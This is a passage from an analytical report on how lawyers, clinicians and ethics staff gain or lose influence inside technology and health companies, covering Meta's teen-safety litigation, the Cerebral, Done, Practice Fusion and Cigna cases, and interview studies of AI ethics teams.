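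The best evidence of legal control over the team's work is an internal chat from July 2023, which MLex (2026) describes. Fogu's team was preparing slides on teenagers' safety for Mosseri and Max Eulenstein, Instagram's head of product. One company lawyer began editing the slides, and at least five others joined in. They changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it.

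The lawyers also removed figures showing that teenagers were seeing bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. Fogu wrote in the chat that the changes "could change the outcome of the discussions". Meagan Palatino, another member of the team, guessed that the lawyers did not want a "paper trail" to leaders who might have to testify. She also copied a lawyer's instruction that the slides should leave "no litigation exposure risk for Max or Adam". Cristina Foung, a colleague, wrote that the aim was to avoid more "facebook files", a reference to the Wall Street Journal's 2021 series based on leaked research.

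In court, Fogu played down the edits. He said "worried" and "care deeply" meant the same thing, and that when the lawyers removed something from the start of the presentation, the team made sure it appeared later. He told Meta's lawyer that the 1.5 figure was on a different slide. If so, Mosseri may have received the most important warning anyway. Mosseri called the chat "all news to me" and said he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. He thought legal review helped make sure the information he received was accurate.

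Lawyers have a proper role in checking such figures. Teenagers might see more of some content because they use Instagram more, for example, and an executive would need to know whether the comparison allowed for that. But a statistician or a clinician could check this better than a lawyer. Also, the instruction Palatino copied was about exposure to litigation, and nothing in the quoted chat suggests that the lawyers thought the numbers were wrong.

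### Research that Meta stopped or deleted

Two former researchers from Meta's virtual reality division made similar complaints. In September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage told a US Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn has a research doctorate, and Savage was a user experience researcher, studying how people use a product. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10. He said his manager then ordered the recording and notes deleted.

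Meta said the researchers had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in the division since 2022, including some on young people's safety. That number doesn't show whether lawyers removed findings from the studies. Meta also said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That could justify destroying a recording, but it would not stop a researcher from writing down, without names, that a young child had received sexual approaches.

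Plaintiffs' filings that became public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta did not continue the project. The plaintiffs say it buried evidence of harm, while Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Meta's objection is reasonable, because participants in such a study know they have given up Facebook and may expect to feel better. But the usual remedy is a better study, and Meta had the users and staff to run one.

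Less is known about an exhibit from the Los Angeles trial that concerned deleting survey data on users' emotions. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, accused Meta of deleting evidence and mocked Mosseri for testifying that deleting data does not prove culpability. He was right that deletion alone does not prove it, since companies also delete data to protect privacy or save money. To judge this deletion, one would need to know who ordered it and whether anyone expected a lawsuit at the time.

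### Verdicts and settlements

| Case | Outcome | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, state court | Jury verdict, March 2026 | Meta and Google were negligent in designing their platforms and owed one young woman $6 million |
| New Mexico, state court | Judge's ruling, August 2026 | Meta was a public nuisance; $942 million in total, and changes to its platforms |
| Tennessee, state court | Settlement, August 2026 | Nothing on whether Meta broke the law |
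| Oakland, federal court | Settlement worth about $17 billion | The judge approved the deal but did not rule on the states' claims |

The Los Angeles case came closest to testing the design decisions. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. To find negligence, a jury has to decide that a company failed to take reasonable care, so warnings from its own staff are directly relevant.

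In New Mexico, $567 million of the total is to address teenagers' mental health. The judge also told Meta to get better at identifying users under 13 and removing their accounts (Open Magazine, *A US Judge Just Called Meta a 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). The state's attorney general hopes the ruling will lead to a wider examination of how technology companies can harm children (Newsday, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico another $25 billion, but that was for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

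Tennessee's case was already before a jury when it settled. The executive who runs Instagram's algorithm had testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. That may be true over many years, but it is hard to reconcile with Volichenko's account of managers who feared any fall in use. Hall (2026), in *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*, reports that the state won a record settlement and new safety rules.

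The Oakland trial began on 18 August, with four states presenting the first part of a case that 29 had brought. Meta settled before the jury reached a verdict, which would only have advised the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She approved the settlement after a hearing in which she also raised concerns about how Meta was using attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The California Attorney General announced the deal as part of a coalition of 51 attorneys general.

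Meta will pay the money over ten years, but about $5.3 billion of it depends on YouTube and TikTok, half on each. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, for Meta to owe that half, each company must introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks, and pay a matching amount. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead, and Meta argued in an open letter to both companies that the protections would be truly effective only if all three adopted them.

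The daily limit and night mode resemble Take a Break and Quiet Mode. The settlement also limits features that encourage social comparison, including like counts, according to PBS. By threatening a very large penalty, the states obtained stronger versions of measures that Instagram staff had proposed or tested years before.

### Why lawsuits expose research and discourage it

Without the lawsuits, the public would probably not know that 1.8% of teenagers used Take a Break or that lawyers had rewritten the well-being team's slides. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. Volichenko testified because the states had subpoenaed him.

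Legal privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, limits which internal discussions come to light. A company can try to extend it to ordinary discussions by copying in a lawyer. Volichenko testified that Meta routinely marked as privileged "essentially anything that we wouldn't want the public to see". Meta's lawyers denied any wrongdoing. The states received the full 2023 chat only on the day the jury saw it, after Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Meta had wrongly redacted its lawyers' business advice as legal advice.

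The same powers make it riskier for a company to study its own products. If a study finds harm and the company does too little about it, the study becomes evidence that the company knew. Without a study, executives can say they had seen no data, as Zuckerberg did after 18 experts raised concerns about cosmetic surgery filters. Meta's behaviour after the 2021 leak fits this incentive. Mosseri testified that Instagram moved sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and reduced other employees' access to it. This makes another leak less likely, but a designer working on notifications may never see what a colleague has learned about sleep.

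Not doing research also carries legal risks. A negligence case can depend on what a company should have known, and a company that did no research has no findings to use in its defence. In Oakland both sides relied on the same internal survey of teenagers. The states pointed to the one in five who felt worse after using Meta's apps, and Meta pointed to the 41% who felt positive. A company is in the worst position if it found a harm, kept it quiet and did nothing, so a sensible company would keep doing research and record how it responded. But this protection matters little to a manager who expects to leave the company before any trial.

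Lawsuits can also affect independent research, because a company that expects outside experts to become paid witnesses against it has one more reason to refuse them data. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for the states, told the Oakland jury that there was a "clear causal path" from heavy social media use to poor mental health. Her conclusion could still be right, but under cross-examination she acknowledged that she had never published such a definite conclusion in an academic paper, and that she had earned more than $500,000 in five years as an expert for plaintiffs.

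The Oakland settlement is meant to move some of this work outside Meta. It sets up an independent foundation for research on social media, and an independent auditor will assess whether the new safeguards work. However, the states must apparently treat the audit reports as confidential, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Tech Policy Press. Parents could then, as in 2021, have no figures to check the company's claim that a safeguard is successful.

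## Does a clinical licence give more power in health technology companies?

A licence gives clinicians in health technology companies the power to refuse to prescribe a drug or sign a decision that the law reserves for them. Their counterparts at chatbot and social media companies lack this power. But a refusal usually affects one patient, and the company can often find another clinician to sign. In four cases that American prosecutors and courts documented, licensed people approved what managers wanted far more often than they stopped it. Some did refuse, and at the telehealth company Cerebral their refusals may have kept the company from meeting a prescribing target.

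### When the product is care

A company needs a licensed clinician registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration to prescribe Adderall, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Federal rules require every prescription for a controlled drug to serve a legitimate medical purpose, and a clinician who knowingly breaks this rule can go to prison and lose their licence. Many states also require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer can refuse payment on medical grounds. Medical boards may have authority over those doctors too, as the Arizona court found in Murphy's case.

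A prescriber can truthfully tell a manager "I could lose my licence over this", while a psychologist who dislikes a notification usually can't. The company also can't sell anything without the prescriber's signature. How much bargaining power this gives the prescriber depends on how easily the company can hire someone else and who actually controls the medical practice.

### Who controls the practice

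Most American states restrict the corporate practice of medicine. A company owned by people who are not doctors may not practise medicine and, in stricter states such as California and New York, may not employ doctors to do so. Florida mostly lets companies employ doctors. Lawmakers and courts did not want a corporation's duties to its shareholders to govern treatment, a concern close to the idea of dual loyalty.

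Telehealth companies usually comply by splitting the business in two. A doctor owns the medical practice, which engages the clinicians, and investors own a management company, which holds the brand, software and marketing budget. Under a long-term contract, the management company runs almost everything except treatment, for a fee that can absorb most of the practice's income. A further agreement often lets the management company decide who may own the practice's shares. If the owner resists, the company can have the shares transferred to a more cooperative doctor for a token price.

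A doctor is formally in charge, but the management company may decide how long appointments last, what to promise in advertisements and which clinicians keep getting work. Through these decisions, it can influence prescribing without telling anyone what to prescribe.

Oregon's Senate Bill 951, which the governor signed in June 2025, targets this arrangement. It stops the people who own or run a management company from also controlling the practice it manages, and limits agreements over the practice's shares. The management company may not have the final say on hiring and dismissing clinicians, clinical standards, or how long clinicians spend with patients. The law also voids many contract terms that stop clinicians from competing with the company or criticizing it. It applied to new arrangements from January 2026, and existing ones have until 2029 to comply.

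However, Oregon exempted telemedicine practices with no physical location in the state from the law's main restrictions. Cerebral had no clinics, so the law would have done little to restrain it.

California's Senate Bill 351, signed in October 2025, bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with the judgement of doctors and dentists in practices they invest in. These investors may not decide which tests a patient needs or how many patients a doctor must see in a given time, and the attorney general can take them to court. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1415, requires management companies and investors to notify the state about certain deals. Much of Senate Bill 351 restates rules that California already applied to corporations in general. It is unclear whether the bill covers venture capital funds, the usual backers of young telehealth companies.

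### Prescribing targets at Cerebral

Cerebral sold monthly subscriptions for online mental health care. In an agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), it admitted that it had pushed its prescribers to prescribe more so that patients would stay subscribed. But Cerebral had a reason to blame its former chief executive, who was not a party to the agreement.

In May 2021 that chief executive learned that the share of patients on medication plans who got a prescription after their first visit had fallen from about 95% in January to 91% in March. He called the measure the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY" and wanted it back at 95%. The measure included all these patients, whatever their diagnosis, and some company leaders knew that no medical research supported the target.

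He made the chief medical officer and two clinical managers responsible for reaching it. In July the chief medical officer, the most senior clinician in the company, told colleagues there were good reasons not to prescribe at a first visit, for example when a patient wanted time to think or was seeking drugs. But the same month, the chief medical officer and three managers called 45 prescribers to discuss their rates, using notes that described 90% to 95% as optimal.

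The prescribers could refuse, and many evidently did. The prescribing rate fell to about 83% by December 2021 and did not recover, despite pressure from Cerebral. The company offered bonuses to supervisors who raised the rate. Supervisors also had to question prescribers who left more than a fifth of new patients without a prescription, and could discipline them. Some prescribers complained of "pill pushing", and managers reduced the pressure. Cerebral's patients may have changed as it grew, so refusals may not explain the whole decline.

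The company had more success with stimulants. In October 2021 it found that retention was about 5% to 8% higher among ADHD patients who received a controlled drug than among those who received another medicine. The next month, 52.7% of its 2,128 patients with ADHD and no other condition had a stimulant prescription. Managers set out to raise this to 70% within two months and eventually to nearly 100%. From December to February they emailed more than 500 clinicians, asking them to look again at the charts of over 1,700 patients. According to the company's own analysis, 240 of 800 flagged patients received prescriptions in one month because of the emails.

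These emails may have worked better because they looked like clinical advice. Stimulants are generally the recommended first treatment for adults with ADHD, and Cerebral called its campaign a "Clinical Quality Improvement Plan". A company can legitimately check whether its clinicians follow guidelines. But some prescribers doubted that their patients had ADHD, and a guideline on treating ADHD applies only to patients who have it.

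Pay also favoured prescribing stimulants. Clinicians typically earned $35 to $45 a visit. They got another $10 for checking a patient's history of controlled drugs, a sensible precaution, but until May 2022 Cerebral paid this only for patients with ADHD. Nurses who covered for absent clinicians earned $10 for each ordinary prescription and $25 for each controlled one. If a prescriber refused, the patient could ask for another prescriber. Cerebral had a clinical advisory board that included experts in psychiatry, but did not consult it before either campaign.

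In March 2022 some of Cerebral's leaders wrote to the chief executive that "clinical quality and ethics are not factored into decisions". The next month Matthew Truebe, a former vice president who was not a clinician, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for complaining about unsafe practices. Open Minds' *Cerebral Pauses New Stimulant Prescriptions In Wake Of DOJ Investigation* (2022) reports that in May the company stopped prescribing stimulants to new ADHD patients, shortly before it disclosed a grand jury subpoena. Cerebral then dismissed the chief executive and gave his job to the chief medical officer. By mid-October 2022 it had stopped prescribing controlled drugs altogether.

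Under the 2024 agreement, Cerebral forfeited $3.65 million and avoided prosecution. Prosecutors deferred a further $2.92 million penalty because the company said it could not pay. The agreement runs until spring 2027. Cerebral told prosecutors that it had hired more compliance staff and improved its clinical procedures, Healthcare Dive reported. It had separately agreed to pay more than $7 million over its handling of patients' data and its cancellation practices. The U.S. Department of Justice also sued the former chief executive, Kyle Robertson, in that case.

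### Thirty seconds a refill at Done

Done, a Californian company founded by Ruthia He, offered a similar subscription for ADHD treatment. In November 2025 a jury convicted her and David Brody, the company's clinical president, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and to commit health care fraud. On 7 July 2026 a judge sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million.

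The fullest summary is the IRS's announcement, *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced to 72 months* (2026). It is the winning side's account, but the jury had tested its main claims. Prosecutors said the scheme had distributed more than 37 million Adderall pills. Done limited first appointments to half the usual length and pressured clinicians to prescribe stimulants to people they did not believe had ADHD. Software then generated refill requests, and some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Done paid clinicians up to $60,000 a month to sign prescriptions, sometimes at a rate of one every 30 seconds.

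Brody personally prescribed 394,324 pills, an average of about 60 each, to 6,559 people he had never examined and whose records he had not read. At his own estimate of 30 seconds per refill, he could have signed one refill for each person in less than 55 hours.

Clinical leaders at Done repeatedly warned the founder of legal consequences, and she replied that she would buy a luxury car for the "first person to get arrested". When a prescriber worried about the law, Brody told her to prescribe "no matter what". Done dismissed or did not hire clinicians who would not take part, and it barred independent practitioners from discharging patients. A clinician who left kept a clean record, but the patients stayed with Done and someone else could sign their refills.

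National pharmacy chains did more to stop the pills from reaching patients. Pharmacists have their own licences and must not fill a prescription that they know has no legitimate medical purpose. When the chains began blocking Done's prescriptions, the company could not fire their pharmacists, so its founder set up another entity, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get round the blocks.

After the 2024 arrests, Done said it strongly disagreed with the charges and would keep serving its patients. Both defendants pleaded not guilty. The U.S. Department of Justice has also announced the indictment of a digital health company and a medical practice over a $100 million Adderall scheme, evidently the same one.

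### An opioid maker's alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for keeping patients' records and earned money partly from drug companies, which could pay for alerts that appeared while a doctor was seeing a patient. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true, an opioid maker agreed to pay $959,700 for an alert about pain and for related research. *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions*, an academic article on the case, identifies the maker as Purdue Pharma.

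Practice Fusion calculated that the alert would bring its client 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. The client's marketing staff then helped design it. The alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain and choose from a list of treatments. At the marketers' request, the list included extended-release opioids, which are more dangerous than short-acting ones. The list also included physiotherapy and ordinary painkillers, with no advice on when each treatment was suitable.

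The company's chief medical officer approved that addition, despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs. While the alert was still in development, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline telling doctors to start with short-acting opioids and the lowest effective dose. The chief medical officer read the guideline, but the alert did not follow it. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a clinician who could probably have prevented large-scale harm, because one refusal might have kept the option out of every user's software.

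The statement records no clinician who refused. The people who raised doubts saw legal problems. A Practice Fusion employee warned a colleague in 2014 about letting sponsors influence clinical decisions, and a lawyer for the opioid maker considered pausing the alert in December 2016. The alert stayed in use until the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

Doctors who used the software could ignore the alert, but they did not know who had paid for it. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist who had used Practice Fusion for five years, learned of the deal only when prosecutors announced it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). She did not recall seeing the alert and called the arrangement "evil". Doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not.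 Those who received it may also have seen more patients in pain, so the comparison alone does not show how much the alert changed prescribing, though the academic article estimates tens of thousands of additional prescriptions.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in January 2020, including a $25.4 million criminal fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The civil settlement also covered allegations, which the company did not admit, about 13 other sponsored alerts. Its parent, Allscripts, said the conduct came before it bought Practice Fusion in 2018, according to KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System*. The deal for the alert did come before the purchase, but the alert kept running for more than a year after the purchase began. Later in 2020,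 Purdue pleaded guilty to federal charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

The settlement also required an outside body to approve every sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it. Prosecutors chose the body for a three-year term, according to a filing by the parent company, Veradigm (2020), formerly Allscripts. The body's members could refuse an alert without asking the sales department, which needed the sponsors' money.

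### Cigna's medical directors

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, wanted its doctors to approve denials of payment, whereas the companies in the other three cases wanted clinicians to prescribe. Cigna's PxDx system compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is not on Cigna's list, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

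Citing internal documents, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

Spending four minutes on each claim would have taken 20,000 hours, the equivalent of nearly 60 doctors working full time for two months. The claims were mostly for a few hundred dollars, so Cigna might have found it cheaper to pay them than to review them that way. In 2014 it estimated that adding one nervous system test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal denials under PxDx.

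Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

A clinician also helped to create the system. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, was Cigna's chief medical officer, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. He told ProPublica that PxDx was designed to catch unnecessary or harmful care and that reviewing each claim by hand would waste money. He has a point about consistency, since a good list treats identical claims alike and a tired reviewer may not. But doctors then make the medical judgement when they write the list, and the medical director who signs adds almost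 nothing to it.

Cigna calls the reporting misleading. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a California lawsuit, the company says PxDx speeds up approvals and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial. It has also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient gets care.

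California law allows only a licensed doctor, or another competent licensed professional, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it complied because doctors made the final decision. In March 2025 a federal judge rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had promised that a medical director would decide, and the judge found that this did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also dismissed a claim for unpaid benefits, and found that the algorithm, PxDx, had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

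The case is still far from a decision. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August. In it, both sides proposed March 2027 as the date to finish their written arguments about whether the case can cover other patients. The court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

The reports name no medical director who refused to sign PxDx denials, but one, Debby Day, resisted the pace of Cigna's other reviews. She recalled colleagues saying they could not do a good job in the four minutes allowed for requests to approve treatment in advance, according to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Cigna had threatened to fire her for working too slowly.

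### What a refusal can stop

| Clinician | What a refusal stops | How the company can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber at Cerebral | One prescription | Ask the prescriber to reconsider, or let the patient switch |
| Prescriber at Done | One prescription or refill | Dismiss the prescriber and use another |
| Medical director at Cigna | A denial or a batch of them | Give the claims to another medical director |
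| Chief medical officer at Practice Fusion | An alert shown to every user | Overrule or replace the officer |
| Doctor using Practice Fusion | Opioids for one patient | Show the alert again at a later visit |

The clinicians with the clearest legal right to refuse could protect the fewest people. The chief medical officers could have protected far more, but the law did not require their approval for a prescribing target or an alert. Their influence depended on jobs that their employers could take away.

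A signature can also make a decision look more careful than it was. A patient whose denial is signed by a doctor will probably assume that the doctor thought about the case, and a pharmacist who receives a prescription will assume that someone examined the patient. Done and, if the plaintiffs are right, Cigna needed clinicians' signatures more than their opinions. Such a signature is worse for the patient than no signature, because it gives others less reason to check the decision. Signing is also risky for the clinician, who remains answerable for a decision that software made.

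The time a company allows for a decision is a fairly good test of whether it wants a clinician's judgement or only a signature. Nobody can judge in 30 seconds whether a patient has ADHD, or needs a stimulant after a year without an appointment. Clinicians also need to see the relevant records and be able to refuse without losing pay. A regulator could check all three conditions from the company's own data, without deciding whether any particular prescription was right.

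Companies can fairly argue that they need to measure clinicians' work, because clinicians vary widely and some prescribe carelessly, which the companies would not otherwise notice. Few people would criticize an employer for emailing doctors about patients who had missed a needed vaccine. Cerebral's mistake was to judge clinicians by targets it had chosen for their effect on subscriptions. If it had tracked how many patients improved, or how many diagnoses a second clinician confirmed, its emails to clinicians could have made care safer.

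### Clinical leaders who stopped a product

Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in 2018, is a counterexample. American law makes a laboratory's director personally responsible for the quality of its tests. Adam Rosendorff, a doctor who was Theranos's laboratory director when it began selling tests to the public in 2013, testified that he had warned its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that the tests were not ready. She went ahead, and he resigned the next year. Kingshuk Das, a pathologist who later held the post, decided that the company's own testing devices were unfit for use on patients. He testified that he had voided 50,000 to 60,000 results.

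The two directors had the same legal responsibility, but Das took over after federal inspectors found serious faults in the laboratory, when Theranos could no longer ignore its director without risking its right to operate. Das's decision came too late for patients who had already acted on the results.

Cerebral is at best a partial counterexample. Its chief medical officer became chief executive and stopped the company from prescribing controlled drugs, but had first spent a year responsible for raising prescription rates, and prosecutors were already investigating by then.

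Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, and Richard Stott, a clinical psychologist, founded Yara AI, a small start-up that offered an AI therapy chatbot. They closed it in 2025, before a regulator made them. Braidwood told Fortune that such chatbots become dangerous when someone in crisis turns to them. Yara was also short of money and had only a few thousand users, so the founders gave up much less than Cerebral or Done would have. It is unclear how much of the decision was Stott's.

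There is little evidence that clinical leadership generally makes digital health products safer. In 2022, Day and colleagues, including researchers at the investment firm Rock Health, scored 224 digital health companies by their clinical trials and regulatory filings. They found that 44% had neither, and that better-funded companies did not have noticeably stronger evidence. The analysis did not compare companies led by clinicians with the rest.

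Research on hospitals is more encouraging but only loosely relevant. Amanda Goodall found in 2011 that highly ranked American hospitals were more likely to have a doctor as chief executive, and that quality scores were about 25% higher in hospitals run by doctors, but good hospitals may find it easier to recruit eminent doctors. A hospital's chief executive also has authority over the whole organization, whereas a start-up's chief medical officer usually reports to a founder. Clinicians in top jobs can still put growth first. Done's clinical president was a doctor, and so was the man who helped Cigna build PxDx.

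## How do ethics staff gain and lose influence inside a company?

Ethics staff mostly have as much influence as product teams and senior managers choose to give them. They gain it by being useful to a team early, or by showing that a harm could turn into a lawsuit or a scandal. They can lose it within weeks if a reorganization moves their allies or a launch date gets close. Researchers know this mainly from interviews with the staff, which are better evidence of their tactics than of how much products changed.

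### What has changed since 2023

Most of the detail comes from two interview studies, and both are ageing. Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and observed about 40 hours of conferences, talks and webinars in 2022. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies in the United States between February and July 2023. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Five were contractors or volunteers. It was a bad time for ethics teams because companies were cutting staff while rushing to add generative AI to their products, and several interviewees lost their jobs before or after the interview.

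*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research. The review found that in the early studies, ethics work usually depended on a few enthusiasts who improvised. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and written records that count towards some employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

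The balance of power seems to have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers, old and new, reported that companies gave ethics work a lower priority than other AI development. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still described ethics teams that were short of people and time. The review can't show how often ethics staff changed a product, because 106 of the papers relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

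### Waiting for an invitation

One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees belonged to an ethics team that had its own managers, engineers and designers but no product. Its members were supposed to "go out and find the products to work with". The product teams that agreed to work with ethics staff were often those with spare time and a personal interest in fairness, not necessarily those with the riskiest products.

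Many potential hosts for ethics staff may not know that an ethics team exists. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny and drawn from personal contacts, but *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), whose title abbreviates "responsible AI", describes a similar problem. The researchers sat in on meetings at one technology organization in 2023, intending to improve its templates and checklists, and found that developers' resistance to using them was the more pressing problem.

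The largest record of ethics work that teams take up voluntarily comes from Google. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, analysed more than 70 workshops that reached about 1,000 people between 2019 and 2025. Each workshop lasted one or two days. The facilitators wrote a story about the future effects of the team's technology, and participants played users, regulators or people who wanted to misuse it. The team then discussed which values were at stake and drew up commitments.

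Teams that wrote their workshop commitments into quarterly goals or product requirements tended to keep discussing them. Workshops that ended in general discussion "typically left little trace". Teams close to a major launch often postponed their session, although that was when they most needed it. Most of the authors are current or former Google employees. They did not formally measure outcomes, and they have no data on teams that never signed up. However, they ran the programme and have little reason to exaggerate how quickly its effects disappeared, so these findings are fairly credible.

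Ethics staff who are invited into a project may still lack access or authority. One ethics team in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had to write its own software to collect a product's answers because the product team would not provide a test version that matched what users saw. A scientist on an ethics team, brought in three months before an important launch, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

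Some ethics teams turned a voluntary review into a compulsory one. At first, they went "banging on virtual doors" to get people to use it. Once company leaders required the review, product teams expected it and thought about possible harms beforehand. A compulsory review also continues after the person who campaigned for it has left.

### Harm as legal risk

Product managers can estimate what a feature will earn by the end of a quarter, but the harm it might do is usually uncertain and may fall on people outside the company. Ethics staff therefore try to show what the harm could cost the company. Ahlawat and colleagues found that citing regulation worked best. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer who said the law required a change could "override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Scandals also helped, and ethics staff had more freedom to change products during elections or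 public unrest, when a mistake would be especially embarrassing. One engineer's emergency work on sensitive content led to a broader project on the subject.

But a harm that carries no legal risk may get no attention. A manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix hurt the product and the company faced no near-term legal danger, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". On some teams, compliance took up a significant part of the goals and left too few resources for helping users understand or control the product. Legal caution can also lead to a bad fix. If a company blocks words for certain groups of people to keep its model from insulting them, the model may also stop mentioning those groups.

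Other staff present ethics as product quality, as Kate did when she offered to help teams "make a better product". This gets them into teams' discussions. But Lange and colleagues warn that if staff always justify ethics as "good for the product", they may lose the ability to question the product itself. The argument also favours large groups of users. An engineer who wanted to promote local civic content met resistance because such a "little sliver of content" would not improve the product team's main figures.

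### Allies and reorganizations

Ethics staff without formal authority depend on knowing the right people. Dave, the trust and safety worker in Ali and colleagues' study, would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, said she had to contact engineers often enough to get things done but not so often that she annoyed them.

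These relationships are hard to hand over to a successor, and technology companies reorganize often. James, the intern who had to prove that harm would cost his company money, had three managers in three months. He could not find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 reduced it to seven, and the company laid off the remaining members in March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI but lost a group whose job was to help product teams apply them.

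One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said an ethics team's work "can be wiped out overnight". Another company laid off a senior ethics employee, and a colleague was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

Ethics staff have more lasting influence through tools than through friendships with colleagues. Several ethics teams built measures of fairness or offensive content into their company's A/B testing software, so that every experiment reported them automatically. These measures keep running after the people who built them leave, though product teams can still ignore the results.

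### Asking for less

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff often scaled back their requests before anyone had refused them. One interviewee suggested fixes that a team could add just before launch and spent little time recommending better training data, which would have taken longer, because product teams seldom thought about ethics until the end of development. Another described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them, but the product team saw its ability to handle them as a selling point. The product team kept that ability and accepted more cautious advice about other parts of the system.

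A compromise like this may be the best result available. Several interviewees also thought it right that product managers made the final decision, since a product has to be useful and affordable as well as safe. But if ethics staff ask only for what they expect to get, managers never refuse a larger request, and there is no record of one. A director can then sincerely believe that ethical problems "rarely surface", as one interviewed by Ali and colleagues did. Interviewees at more than one company said staff had known before release about problems that later made the news.

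*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software workers and found somewhat more encouraging results. Of the 123 who said that their employer's software raised ethical issues, 61% felt that their opinions on the issues were valued. About a quarter could rarely or never intervene, and 27% said that telling senior colleagues rarely or never affected the final product. Few of these people were ethics specialists, and people can feel valued without changing anything.

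Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees believed that speaking up was riskier for people from marginalized groups. In the survey, however, women and Black respondents were more likely than men and white respondents to feel that their views were valued. The two largest groups in the survey were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the survey researchers could not separate the effects of sex, race and country.

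### How far this applies to clinicians

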